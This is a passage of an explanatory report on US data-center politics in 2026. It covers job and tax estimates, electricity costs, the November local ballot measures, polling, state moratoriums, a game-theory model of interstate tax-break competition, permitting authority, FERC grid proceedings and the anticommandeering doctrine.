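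Economists usually calculate such totals with an input-output model, which traces how spending in one industry passes through others. They start with the workers who build or run the data center. They then add jobs at suppliers, such as electrical equipment makers, and jobs that depend on what all these workers spend, such as those in restaurants. According to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), the results are gross impacts, which do not show how many of the workers would have had other jobs anyway. An electrician's job counts as supported by the data center even if the electrician would otherwise have wired a hospital.

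In a state with a shortage of electricians, the net gain could be much smaller than the gross gain. But the supply of workers can grow. A union official in Northern Virginia told JLARC that demand from data centers had helped expand an apprenticeship class from 300 to 500. A series of projects in one region can also keep construction workers steadily employed, even though each building takes only about a year.

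The difference between gross and direct jobs also explains why two Virginia figures for forgone tax per job are so far apart. In its November update, JLARC credits the exemption with 29 jobs for every $1 million in forgone tax, as Scott (2026) reports in *JLARC*, an article for a Virginia radio site. That is about $34,000 a job, compared with $1.15 million in the tax department's data. The higher figure is the exemption divided by new permanent jobs at the data centers, while JLARC counts jobs across the economy. JLARC's estimate has fallen sharply from the 84 jobs per $1 million in its 2024 study.

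The jobs are generally good. JLARC found that data center employees and contractors in Virginia earned about $100,000 a year on average. Construction electricians started at about $24 an hour and could earn about $56 once fully trained, without a college degree. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Community and Economic Impacts of Data Centers* (2026) claims that data centers create careers paying more than twice the national average wage. JLARC's figure is closer to one and a half times the average, perhaps because it includes contractors such as security guards. At either wage, the permanent jobs are too few to raise incomes noticeably across a state.

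### Electricity bills

According to Boak and Daly, Trump promised in July that data centers would make families' electricity bills "actually come down". He said companies would build their own power plants, have "a lot of electricity left over" and put it into the grid.

Data centers could lower other customers' electricity bills. Much of a bill pays for power plants and transmission lines, which cost about the same however much electricity people use. If a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer can take on part of those fixed costs and reduce everyone else's share. A data center with its own power plant could also help by selling its surplus when other customers need it most.

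If demand outgrows the spare capacity, utilities have to build new plants and lines, which often cost more than the old ones, and they generally recover the money from all their customers. Shortages also raise the wholesale price of power. Households can end up paying more even if each data center pays for the electricity it uses, because both buy from the same market.

JLARC found evidence for both sides in Virginia. A study of utility rates it commissioned concluded that data centers were paying the full cost of their service in 2024, so other customers were not subsidizing them. But another study forecast that, without limits on construction, Virginia's demand for power would double within ten years, mainly because of data centers. If the state ignored its clean energy law, meeting that demand would take a large new gas plant almost every year for 15 years, along with solar, wind and nuclear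 power.

JLARC estimated that the typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, after adjusting for inflation. Boak and Daly report that the consulting firm ICF expects growing demand for electricity to raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030. Data centers are only one source of the growth in demand.

Households also bear a financial risk. A utility might build power plants for data centers that never open or that close early, then recover the cost from its remaining customers. The risk is greatest for small electric cooperatives, which are owned by their customers. JLARC warned that one very large unpaid bill could bankrupt a cooperative.

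State regulators can reduce these costs by putting data centers in a separate customer class and charging them for the new plants and lines they require. Companies have also made voluntary promises to protect households. Neither measure would necessarily stop wholesale prices from rising if supply remained short.

New power plants also bring income to a state. University of Georgia researchers found that data center growth could strain the grid and local water systems in the short term, but also create jobs in expanding the grid and bring investment to aging infrastructure, according to Georgia DOAA's *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), a summary by the state auditor. Customers could later pay for some of the grid expansion through their bills.

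The costs and benefits also fall on different people. A household in Loudoun might pay a few hundred dollars more a year for electricity, but its county collects nearly $3,000 per resident in property tax from data centers. A Dominion customer in a county without data centers would face a similar increase, but their county would receive none of that tax.

A state can spread the gains more widely by taxing the industry directly. Virginia now uses a tax on data centers' electricity to help lower health insurance rates for 200,000 people, according to Yancey's (2026) Cardinal News opinion column, *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*. He warns that this could give the state a financial interest in more data centers.

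## Which states and voters say no, and whether refusal is foolish

In his post, Trump scorned leaders who say no to data centers. Three days earlier, on November 3, 2026, communities in ten states had held 41 local votes on the issue. The side that wanted to limit data centers won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections.

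### The ballot measures of November 3

Some news reports, including Kang's, mention only the 27 restrictions or statements of opposition that voters approved. Voters also defeated 13 measures that favored data centers. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

| What voters did | Votes | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
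| Approved a partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules, public votes on projects or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Approved a nonbinding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Defeated a nonbinding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Defeated a rezoning or other measure that would have helped a project | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
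| Defeated an extra review requirement | 1 | North Dakota |

Nine of the 41 votes were advisory and had no legal force. Many of the bans are also only partial. Voters in the Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 homes (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Trapnell lists five other Ohio towns with outright bans, two more than Ballotpedia counts, probably because Ballotpedia treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

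Other communities can still say yes. In Grove City, Ohio, a developer must now win a local vote before building anything that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Perry, Ohio, developers of very large data centers who want certain tax incentives must first give the community financial guarantees.

The result is lopsided, but these communities are not a random sample of the country. A measure often reaches the ballot because a company has proposed a project nearby or opponents have collected signatures, and more than half of the 41 votes took place in Ohio. Still, voters also backed limits in all six local votes held earlier in 2026. In one, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to require a public vote before the city creates a special tax district for a large development, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures,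 2026*. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, are due to decide three more measures in December.

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) cites electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction as reasons voters opposed data centers. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organizers had campaigned against for years. PBS reports that in rural areas, conservative ranchers and farmers have joined left-leaning environmental groups because both worry about water and shrinking farmland.

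### What the polls measure

In an Embold Research survey published by Heatmap Pro in August, 75% of Americans said they would oppose a new data center near their home. Raw Story reports that this was a 33-point swing against data centers in a year.

The University of Texas and its Texas Politics Project surveyed 1,200 registered Texas voters between August 5 and 13. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that 41% would strongly oppose construction of a data center in their own community, 16% would somewhat oppose it, and 30% would support it. The margin of error was 2.83 percentage points. In October, 71% of Ohioans told pollsters from Bowling Green State University that they favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, according to Trapnell. People who expect to accept data centers later could still support a temporary ban.

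Opinion seems less hostile when the question is about data centers in general. The Economist and YouGov asked whether building them is good or bad. Among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 45% said good and 29% said bad, according to Childs (2026), in *Trump Lashes Out at Data Centre Opponents*. Among other Republicans, 31% said good and 35% said bad. These figures cover only Republicans, so they can't be compared directly with Heatmap's.

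None of these questions is about AI itself. A person can use a chatbot every day and still not want a building the size of several football fields at the end of the road. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Herrington, 77% of Americans said they worried that AI would raise their electricity bills, but that is a concern about one effect of AI, not a judgment on the technology.

Some of the opposition may nevertheless come from people who dislike AI for other reasons. Candidates of both parties also campaigned on job losses and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). A town can't do much about either, but it may be able to stop a data center, so people with broader complaints about AI have a reason to vote against one.

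### How states are restricting data centers

State and local officials can say no by halting approvals, withdrawing tax breaks, or setting conditions that some companies will not accept. New York's freeze on large data centers is the clearest statewide refusal. By May, legislators in at least 14 states were considering moratoriums on data centers, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). Hill County, on the outer edge of the Dallas area, had just imposed what appears to have been the first moratorium in Texas.

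Ohio and Illinois have held back money instead. On May 27 Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, told the state's tax credit authority to stop considering new data center exemptions while legislators studied the industry, according to the Tribune Chronicle (2026). He still called data centers "a critical component" of the modern economy in the announcement, published in Peak of Ohio's *Governor DeWine announces pause of data center tax exemption*. In June, Ohio legislators failed to pass a bill that would have halved the exemption for new data centers. The bill would not have applied to approved projects, even those not yet under construction.

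In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, halted new sales tax exemptions for data centers until lawmakers set tougher standards, according to Fortune (2026). A company can still build in either state if it pays the tax, so these governors have refused only to subsidize data centers.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven bills that tighten regulation of data centers' electricity and water use, Kang reports. In November, voters in Alhambra, a city in Los Angeles County, approved a full ban on data centers, the only one to pass in California that day.

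Companies cancelled 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from the research group Data Center Watch that Childs quotes. By comparison, five technology companies alone expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centers this year, according to PBS. Some of the cancelled projects may have moved to other sites or failed for lack of power or financing.

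Many states still want data centers. In May, 38 offered them some form of sales tax exemption, according to Fortune (2026). By then, Virginia's budget talks had stalled for months over Senate Democrats' attempt to end an exemption worth about $1.6 billion a year.

### The incoming governors

WilmerHale notes that Democrats won most of the governors' races in November. Texas matters most for data centers. About a quarter of the country's planned AI infrastructure would be built there, according to a CNN report that Bickerton cites. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the state to account for about 41% of new American data center capacity by 2028, Kang reports.

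The outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, had already changed course. In November 2025 he celebrated a $40 billion investment by Google and called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". On August 3, 2026, he paused approvals and ordered state agencies to audit every data center seeking a connection to the grid. The pause affected about 1,800 proposed projects, according to Herrington. Abbott's spokesperson told The Texas Tribune (2026) that fewer than 10% of companies had answered the state's requests for information on their power and water use. In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency not to issue permits to data centers until they completed audits of their demands on the grid and water supplies.

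Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated him, promised an "immediate moratorium" on new permits until the legislature passes protections for Texans. According to Bickerton, she wants companies to hire union labor, stop using nondisclosure agreements and prove that households will not pay more for electricity or water. She would also end all subsidies and give residents a say in whether data centers come to their communities.

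Under Abbott's rules, a company could end the pause for its own project by supplying the information and passing the audit, while under Hinojosa's it would have to wait for a new law. The legislature meets in January, as Foxhall notes in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (2026). But Democrats won only the Texas House on November 3, so Hinojosa will need a Republican Senate to agree to her conditions. If the two chambers can't agree on a bill, she will have to choose between a long moratorium and a weaker promise.

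A Democrat also won in Ohio, Kang reports. The party's nominee, Amy Acton, called in the summer for a moratorium on new data centers that do not meet her conditions. A developer would have to cover its own costs, use union labor and build on old industrial land instead of farmland, according to WYSU's *DeWine* (2026). Signal Ohio notes that her plan does not clearly call for reducing the sales tax exemption. DeWine has left that decision to his successor.

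Acton's Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, took a similar position. He wanted data centers to provide free electricity to nearby families, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Ramaswamy, Acton take stances on data centers* (2026). By early August, every candidate for governor of Ohio had proposed some form of moratorium on projects that failed to meet set standards, as Trau reported in *All candidates for Ohio governor have this in common* (2026).

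Kang adds that Democrats won the governors' races in Georgia and Arizona, which could affect construction plans there, but does not report that either winner promised to halt projects. A Democratic victory alone does not show that a state refuses. In Wisconsin's Democratic primary, for example, David Crowley narrowly beat a candidate who had campaigned for a one-year moratorium. Crowley wants local communities to have a veto, according to Fortune.

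### Republican opponents

Abbott is the most prominent of several Republicans who have turned against the industry. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a statewide moratorium on new data centers. Matt Huffman, the Republican speaker of the Ohio House, tried to repeal his state's tax exemption. Childs reports that Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, has been organizing MAGA activists against AI.

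In August, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", referring to Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, according to Fortune (2026). It warned that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians across the country would avoid them. Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, who had attacked him as the "face of data centers".

Republicans lost almost everywhere that year, so it is hard to know how much data centers contributed to Husted's defeat. According to Bickerton, Newsweek found that members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose than those who opposed them. If the supporters were more often Republicans, the party's wider losses would explain part of the difference.

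### Whether refusing is foolish

Trump made his case most directly in August, when he said that as a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" an AI plant or data center because the jobs and taxes are "just enormous", according to Bedayn, Levy and Bauer (2026), in *Trump keeps embracing data centers even as they become toxic*. The Texas Tribune reported that earlier that month he told Punchbowl that data centers could be "bigger than oil" for Texas and that "there are other communities that want it".

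Even if the money is real, refusal is foolish only if the gains exceed the costs and go to the places that accept, and if a place that refuses or waits loses those gains for good.

Whether the gains exceed the losses depends on the place. The nearly $3,000 per resident that Loudoun County collects would be hard to turn down, but a county with low taxes on servers might collect too little to make up for the noise, the new power lines and the strain on its wells. Some of these losses have no market price. Residents who would rather keep their farmland than lower their property tax are choosing what they value, and that isn't foolish just because it costs them money. They can still be wrong about the facts, for instance if they assume a data center always raises electricity bills.

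As in Virginia, the costs often fall on a wider area than the gains, so a county board can benefit its own residents by accepting a project that leaves the region worse off. If a state refuses data centers but those across the border raise the price of power on a shared grid, its households pay more and its treasury gets nothing. This is a good argument for accepting data centers, even if the jobs and tax revenue are smaller than Trump claims.

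Trump also argues that a refused project will go elsewhere. In his August 31 post, which Herrington quotes, he wrote that "there are plenty of other places that want them". He also wrote that "China could not be happier" with candidates who oppose data centers. These claims are hard to reconcile. If another American town takes the project, the first town's refusal does the country little harm and doesn't help China. China gains only if so many places refuse that companies build less in the United States, in which case the first town's project has not gone to another American town. Trump could reply that every refusal causes delay, even when the company eventually finds another site.

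A refused project might also go abroad or never be built. On November 20 Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on companies that build data centers in other countries, though he had not yet discussed it with his staff, according to Rainey (2026), in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them*. If he carried out the threat, companies would have fewer alternatives and American states could demand more from them. A state loses nothing by refusing a project that would never have been built, and energy experts in Texas doubt that developers will build every project that has asked for a grid connection there, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

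### Why states compete

In July Trump told governors and executives that if they did not take the money, somebody else would. A simple game shows why this argument is strong for a single state but weak for the states as a group.

In an example with invented numbers, companies want to build a group of data centers, and two states, A and B, suit them equally well. Each state must decide whether to offer a tax break without knowing what the other will do. If neither offers one, they split the data centers and each gains $50 million. If only A offers one, A gets all the data centers and gains $70 million, and B gets nothing. If both offer one, they split the data centers again, but each gains only $35 million because of the tax it has given up.

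If B offers nothing, A gains 70 with a tax break and 50 without one. If B offers a tax break, A gains 35 by matching it and nothing by abstaining. Either way, A does better by offering one, and B faces the same choice. So both offer tax breaks and gain 35 each, although they would have gained 50 each if both had abstained. The companies keep the other 30. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

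The two states could agree to stop offering tax breaks, but each would then be tempted to break the agreement and take all the projects. An agreement among 50 states is even harder because a single defector could attract many of the projects. When Ohio and Illinois paused their exemptions, they made it slightly easier for other states to do the same.

So far the only cost in the game is the tax break. Data centers also bring noise, demand for water and higher electricity bills. The next table includes these costs in three ways. In two columns, the state that hosts the data centers bears all of these costs. The figure is the cost of hosting every data center, so a state that hosts half bears half. In the last column, the two states share the costs equally wherever the data centers are, as they might on a common power grid. Each cell gives A's result and then B's.

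| | No other costs | Host bears costs of 60 | Host bears costs of 80 | States share costs of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither offers a tax break | 50, 50 | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only A offers one | 70, 0 | 10, 0 | −10, 0 | 30, −40 |
| Both offer one | 35, 35 | 5, 5 | −5, −5 | −5, −5 |

When the host bears costs of 80, the result reverses. Whatever B does, A does better by abstaining: it gets 10 rather than −10 if B also abstains, and 0 rather than −5 if B offers a tax break. So neither state offers one, and each gains 10. If another state takes all the data centers, the state that abstained has avoided a loss.

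If the host's costs are 60, each state does best by copying the other. A should abstain if it expects B to abstain, since it would get 20 instead of 10, but should offer a tax break if it expects B to offer one, since it would get 5 instead of 0. Trust between the states therefore matters, and a public promise by one governor could change what another does. Whatever the other state does, a state should offer a tax break if the host's costs are below 40 and shouldn't if they are above 70. Above 100, it would lose money by hosting data centers even without a tax break, so refusing them altogether would be sensible.

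The dilemma returns in a worse form when states share the costs. State A gains more by offering a tax break whatever State B does, since abstaining would not spare it the costs. Both states then offer one and end up worse off than if nobody had built anything. Most of Texas has its own power grid, so more of its costs stay inside the state. Ohio and Virginia belong to the same regional grid, so they have more reason to worry about each other's decisions.

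The game oversimplifies by treating the number of data centers as fixed and the states as interchangeable. A company that needs a lot of power quickly may have only a few possible sites, and a state that has one of them can ask more of the company and need not offer a tax break.

### Waiting and bargaining

A moratorium is useful if a state learns something during the delay. Suppose a county thinks a project is equally likely to leave it 100 better off or 80 worse off. If it accepts now, it gains 10 on average. If it waits a year and finds out which is true, it can accept only a good project. If the chance that the company is still interested after a year is *q*, waiting is worth half of 100*q*, or 50*q*, which is more than 10 as long as *q* is above 20%.

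The county has less reason to wait if it is already confident that the project is good. If it thinks there is an 80% chance of that, accepting now is worth 64 on average and waiting is worth 80*q*, so waiting is better only if the company is more than 80% likely to come back. Both calculations ignore the tax revenue the county would miss during the year.

Waiting makes more sense for a data center than for many other decisions because a county can't easily undo the project once it's built. Within a year or two, officials may know more about who pays for new power plants and whether demand for AI will justify the current pace of building. The steep fall in technology shares on November 5 showed that investors are unsure about that demand too. But if the boom ends, a county that waited may find that no company wants to build there. It would miss the revenue but avoid being left with a half-empty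 building and a share of the bill for its power supply.

A state that pauses also has to use the time. Abbott's audit and the Ohio legislature's study could both give officials information they need. A moratorium with no study and no plan for new rules mostly postpones the argument.

Many of the officials who have halted projects want better terms. The Daily Signal's *Texas Governor’s Race Could Hinge on Data Center Debate* reports that Abbott wants data centers to pay for their own electricity infrastructure and to take no water that communities need. He also said developers had "dug their own grave" by arriving in communities without first winning them over, according to Stan (2026), *Trump says refusing a data centre is a mistake. Abbott disagrees*. Hinojosa and Acton have longer lists of demands, but both have described terms on which a company could build.

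Trump has given similar advice. In October he said unpopular data centers "have become extremely popular when a financial deal is struck", according to TechSpot's *Trump tells data center companies to make financial deals with local communities* (2026). On November 20 he told communities, "Make the deal. They have plenty of money. Take it." But a community gets a good deal only if the company believes the community might refuse, so a governor who announces in advance that every data center is welcome has little to bargain with.

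Conditions can also amount to a refusal if a company decides that free electricity for the neighbors or union labor on every site costs more than the location is worth. Officials can't know exactly how much they can demand, because companies have an incentive to exaggerate how close they are to leaving.

Trump's charge of foolishness is strongest against a full ban in a place with spare power and water, because residents there give up the chance to hear an offer. Voters approved only five full bans on November 3. If residents of those places would reject a data center at any price, a ban spares them from fighting each new proposal, and they can repeal it if they change their minds.

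## Who decides whether a data center is built

Towns and governors can turn data centers away because a large project needs approval from several bodies, most of them state or local.

### One project's approvals

Suppose the farmland in the earlier example, which includes a wetland, is in Ohio. The company's data center would draw 300 megawatts, and diesel generators would keep it running in a blackout.

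If local rules reserve the land for farming, the company first needs the county or township to rezone it. The elected officials can refuse. If they agree, Ohio voters can force a referendum and overturn the decision. A nearby city may also be able to refuse to extend its water pipes to the site.

The Ohio Environmental Protection Agency decides on permits for air pollution from the generators and for any cooling water the company releases into a river. These permits come from federal laws, the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, but Congress lets states issue them under programs that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves. State officials need a reason based on pollution to refuse a permit and can't do so just because the neighbors object. They can, however, demand cleaner generators or limit how often the company tests them.

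Filling the wetland may require a federal permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Ohio can block even that permit by refusing to certify that the work will meet water quality standards. If the company redrew its plans to avoid the wetland, it might not need any federal permit.

The local utility has to connect the data center on terms that the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approves. Utilities usually have a legal duty to serve customers in their area, so they rarely refuse outright. But a utility may lack capacity for years, and the commission can set terms that make a project unprofitable. In 2025 the commission required large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less.

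A customer this large also affects the high-voltage grid. PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., works with the owners of the lines to study whether the lines can carry the extra load. The owners can delay a connection until they have built whatever the grid needs, and a state board has to approve the route of any major new line. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers, according to *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees PJM. One Ohio utility forecasts enough new demand by 2032 to nearly triple its current peak.

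The company needs all of these approvals, so a single refusal can end the project.

| Approval | Who can stop or delay the project | Where the company can appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | Local board, or voters in a referendum | State court |
| Air and wastewater permits | Ohio Environmental Protection Agency | State appeals commission, then state court |
| Wetland permit | Army Corps of Engineers, or Ohio by refusing to certify the work | Federal court, or the state appeals commission if Ohio refused |
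| Electricity service | Local utility, or the state commission through its terms | State commission, then the Ohio Supreme Court |
| Connection to the high-voltage grid | PJM and the owners of the lines | FERC, then a federal appeals court |

### What Washington controls without a state's consent

Congress controls federal land and has authorized several departments to lease some of their land to private companies. A local zoning board has no vote on the Energy Department's leases. But only some federal land has the power lines, water and fiber connections that a data center needs. In 2025 the department listed 16 of its sites as possible locations, according to *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

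The federal government also controls its own environmental reviews. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. Leasing land, issuing a permit and funding a project can all count as major actions. A private data center that needs nothing from a federal agency doesn't require a review, so a faster process would not help it. A project on federal land may need one, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A company that leases federal land to avoid a zoning board could therefore face a federal review that it would not have faced on private land.

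Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets national limits on pollution and decides which new generators and turbines need a federal permit. It can loosen those requirements without state approval, but states can usually keep their own stricter limits for power plants and generators.

FERC regulates wholesale electricity sales and the rates and terms of interstate transmission. States usually decide where transmission lines go. Congress has allowed FERC to approve a line if a state refuses or delays for more than a year, but only within corridors that the Energy Department has designated. Most of Texas is on a separate grid that is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

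### The July 2025 permitting order

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which told federal agencies to use their powers to speed up construction. The order covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power plants, transmission lines, chips and other equipment they depend on. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, so any data center that meets the order's definition should qualify automatically.

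Much of the order concerns environmental review. Trump told agencies to look for existing exemptions that could cover these projects and to create new ones for work that normally does little environmental harm. He also told them to presume that federal financial help worth less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review. Wildlife officials can examine how ten years of common construction work would affect endangered species all at once, instead of starting again for each site.

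The order also lets officials put projects on a public dashboard with a schedule for each federal approval, which makes delays easier to spot. It gave the Army 180 days to consider whether data centers should have their own nationwide permit, which approves a type of minor work in wetlands and rivers in advance. Trump also told the EPA to revise its air, water and hazardous waste rules where they affect these projects, on both federal and private land.

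All of these instructions are directed to federal officials. Trump claimed no power over zoning, state permits or retail electricity, and he made the order subject to existing law and available money. In the Ohio example, the order could speed up the wetland permit and perhaps simplify the generator permit.

The EPA announced in September 2025 that companies could start some building work unrelated to emissions before getting an air permit. This could save months, but a company that starts early risks owning a half-finished building if the state refuses the permit.

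The most visible results are on federal land. In March 2026 the Energy Department announced a data center at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. In July it chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop another at a similar plant in Paducah, Kentucky. That month it also picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina for a project that would include a data center and two gigawatts of on-site power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

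Private investors would spend more than $100 billion on the Paducah campus, which would draw 1.8 gigawatts, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The department expects about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. NextEra Energy, a power company, would build two gigawatts of gas plants, along with large batteries, and send any surplus to the regional grid. If the plants and the campus both ran at full capacity, the plants would produce only about a tenth more power than the campus used.

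The order is only partly responsible for these projects. The Energy Department had published its list of 16 sites three months before it was signed, and the order replaced one by President Joe Biden, revoked by Trump, that had also told agencies to offer land for AI data centers. The department does not expect construction at Paducah to finish until 2031, two years after Trump leaves office.

Federal officials can turn projects away too. In October 2025 the Energy Department was promoting two sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. By the following August it had stopped accepting the proposals it had asked for and had shifted its attention to Ohio and Kentucky, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

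### The federal grid proceeding

A data center with all its permits can still wait years for power. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider national rules for connecting customers that use more than 20 megawatts to the grid. FERC is independent, so Wright could require it to consider the proposal but could not decide the outcome.

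He wanted faster studies for customers that agree to cut their electricity use when the grid is strained. In its summary of the case, FERC asked the public whether operators could finish these studies within 60 days. It also asked whether large customers should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they require.

FERC responded on June 18, 2026, with separate orders to the country's six regional grid operators instead of a national rule. The orders did not go as far as the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash", according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC will impose its own solutions if the operators fail to act, as quoted in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

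In its order to PJM, FERC made a preliminary finding that PJM's rules appear unjust and unreasonable because they don't clearly explain how it will study service to large customers. FERC gave PJM 60 days to defend its rules or propose better ones. It suggested that the new rules cover customers of 50 megawatts or more, and described a timely study as one taking 60 to 90 days. It also wanted agreements to keep the cost of upgrades from falling on other customers, and new types of service for data centers that can reduce their demand.

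FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators study transmission service for large customers. States would still decide the terms of retail sales, which companies may sell power to a data center, and where data centers can be built. So even if FERC gets everything it asked for, it can only shorten the wait for a grid connection.

In October FERC applied similar limits to PJM. It rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to discriminate (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

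The June proceeding has no final outcome yet. Operators could ask for 90 more days, and the major ones filed proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That review would take much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind, although it would also do more. Other proposals cover flexible demand, customers that bring their own power supply, and clearer information about costs. Interested parties have until about December 15 to reply, according to the energy research group RMI, and FERC then has to decide.

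No one appears to have challenged the June orders in court. A challenge now would be early, since the findings are preliminary and a challenger must first ask FERC to reconsider. FERC's choice to issue separate orders may also have helped prevent lawsuits. Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) compares the orders to earlier proceedings that limited litigation, whereas a national rule on connecting power plants led to lawsuits.

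Consumer advocates could bring a later challenge. Advocates from five states complained that the PJM order does not settle who pays for grid upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026).

The orders bind only the six regional operators, which leaves out most of Texas, most of the Southeast and much of the West.

### The rule against commandeering

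Neither Trump nor Congress can order a governor to approve a data center. The Supreme Court developed this rule, called the anticommandeering doctrine, in three main cases.

In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court considered a federal law meant to make states arrange for the disposal of low-level radioactive waste. A state that failed to do so had to take ownership of the waste and pay for any harm it caused. The Court struck down that part of the law because it effectively forced states to regulate as Congress wished. It reasoned partly that if Congress makes a state adopt an unpopular policy, voters may blame the state's officials rather than the members of Congress who chose it. The argument applies easily to data centers, which many voters dislike.

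In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court extended the rule to officials who carry out laws. Congress had required local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers, and the Court ruled that Congress could not make them help run a federal program. Congress would face the same limit if it ordered county planners to process applications for a federal data center program.

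In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court held that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass a law, just as it cannot order them to pass one. It rejected the argument that the law was valid because it only stopped states from acting and didn't require them to do anything. A federal law that simply forbade states to enact data center moratoriums could fail for the same reason.

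Congress can get around this because, as the Court explained in *Murphy*, a federal law can override state law if it regulates private parties, either by restricting what they do or by giving them rights. The Court's example was the airline deregulation law, which Congress worded as a ban on state regulation but which in effect gave airlines a right to set their own fares and routes. Congress could likewise give companies a right to build data centers that meet certain federal standards. That law would override conflicting zoning rules without requiring state officials to do anything.

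The 1996 Telecommunications Act is a partial precedent. *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, cites it as a case of Congress displacing local zoning. Localities still decide where cell towers go, but they may not effectively prohibit wireless service, and a company can sue if they do. Under a later federal rule, some changes to existing towers are approved automatically if a locality takes too long to decide. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2015 because it did not require localities to act.

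Congress went further in 2005, when it gave FERC exclusive authority to approve sites for liquefied natural gas terminals, though states kept important powers over the terminals under federal air, water and coastal laws. A similar law for data centers could let a federal agency overrule a town. Congress could instead let each state choose whether to apply federal siting standards itself or leave that to a federal agency. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement for strip mining in 1981.

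Congress probably has the power to override state rules on where data centers are built, because a data center is a commercial project that serves customers in many states. It has not used that power, and Trump's plan for preempting state AI laws would largely leave those rules in place.

### A state moratorium on private land

New York's freeze would be difficult for Trump to overturn in court. He accused Hochul of opposing data centers for political reasons (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*), but that motive alone would not make the freeze illegal. The Justice Department would need to show that the freeze conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law, and no federal statute gives companies a general right to build data centers.

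A company could bring its own case, arguing that the freeze discriminates against businesses from other states, which the Constitution forbids. That argument is weak if the freeze applies equally to New York companies. A landowner could claim that the state has taken property without paying for it, but in 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Owners of a data center site can also usually find another use for the land, which weakens the claim.

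State law may offer a better chance, especially where a governor has acted alone. Oregon Governor Tina Kotek paused data center permits statewide. Umatilla, a small Oregon town with more than 20 data center projects operating or in development, declared a state of emergency in October over the revenue it might lose, according to Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). Five of the six council members voted for the resolution, which authorizes the city manager to seek a remedy in court. If an Oregon judge found that Kotek had exceeded her powers, the pause could end without federal help.

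### A project on federal land in an unwilling state

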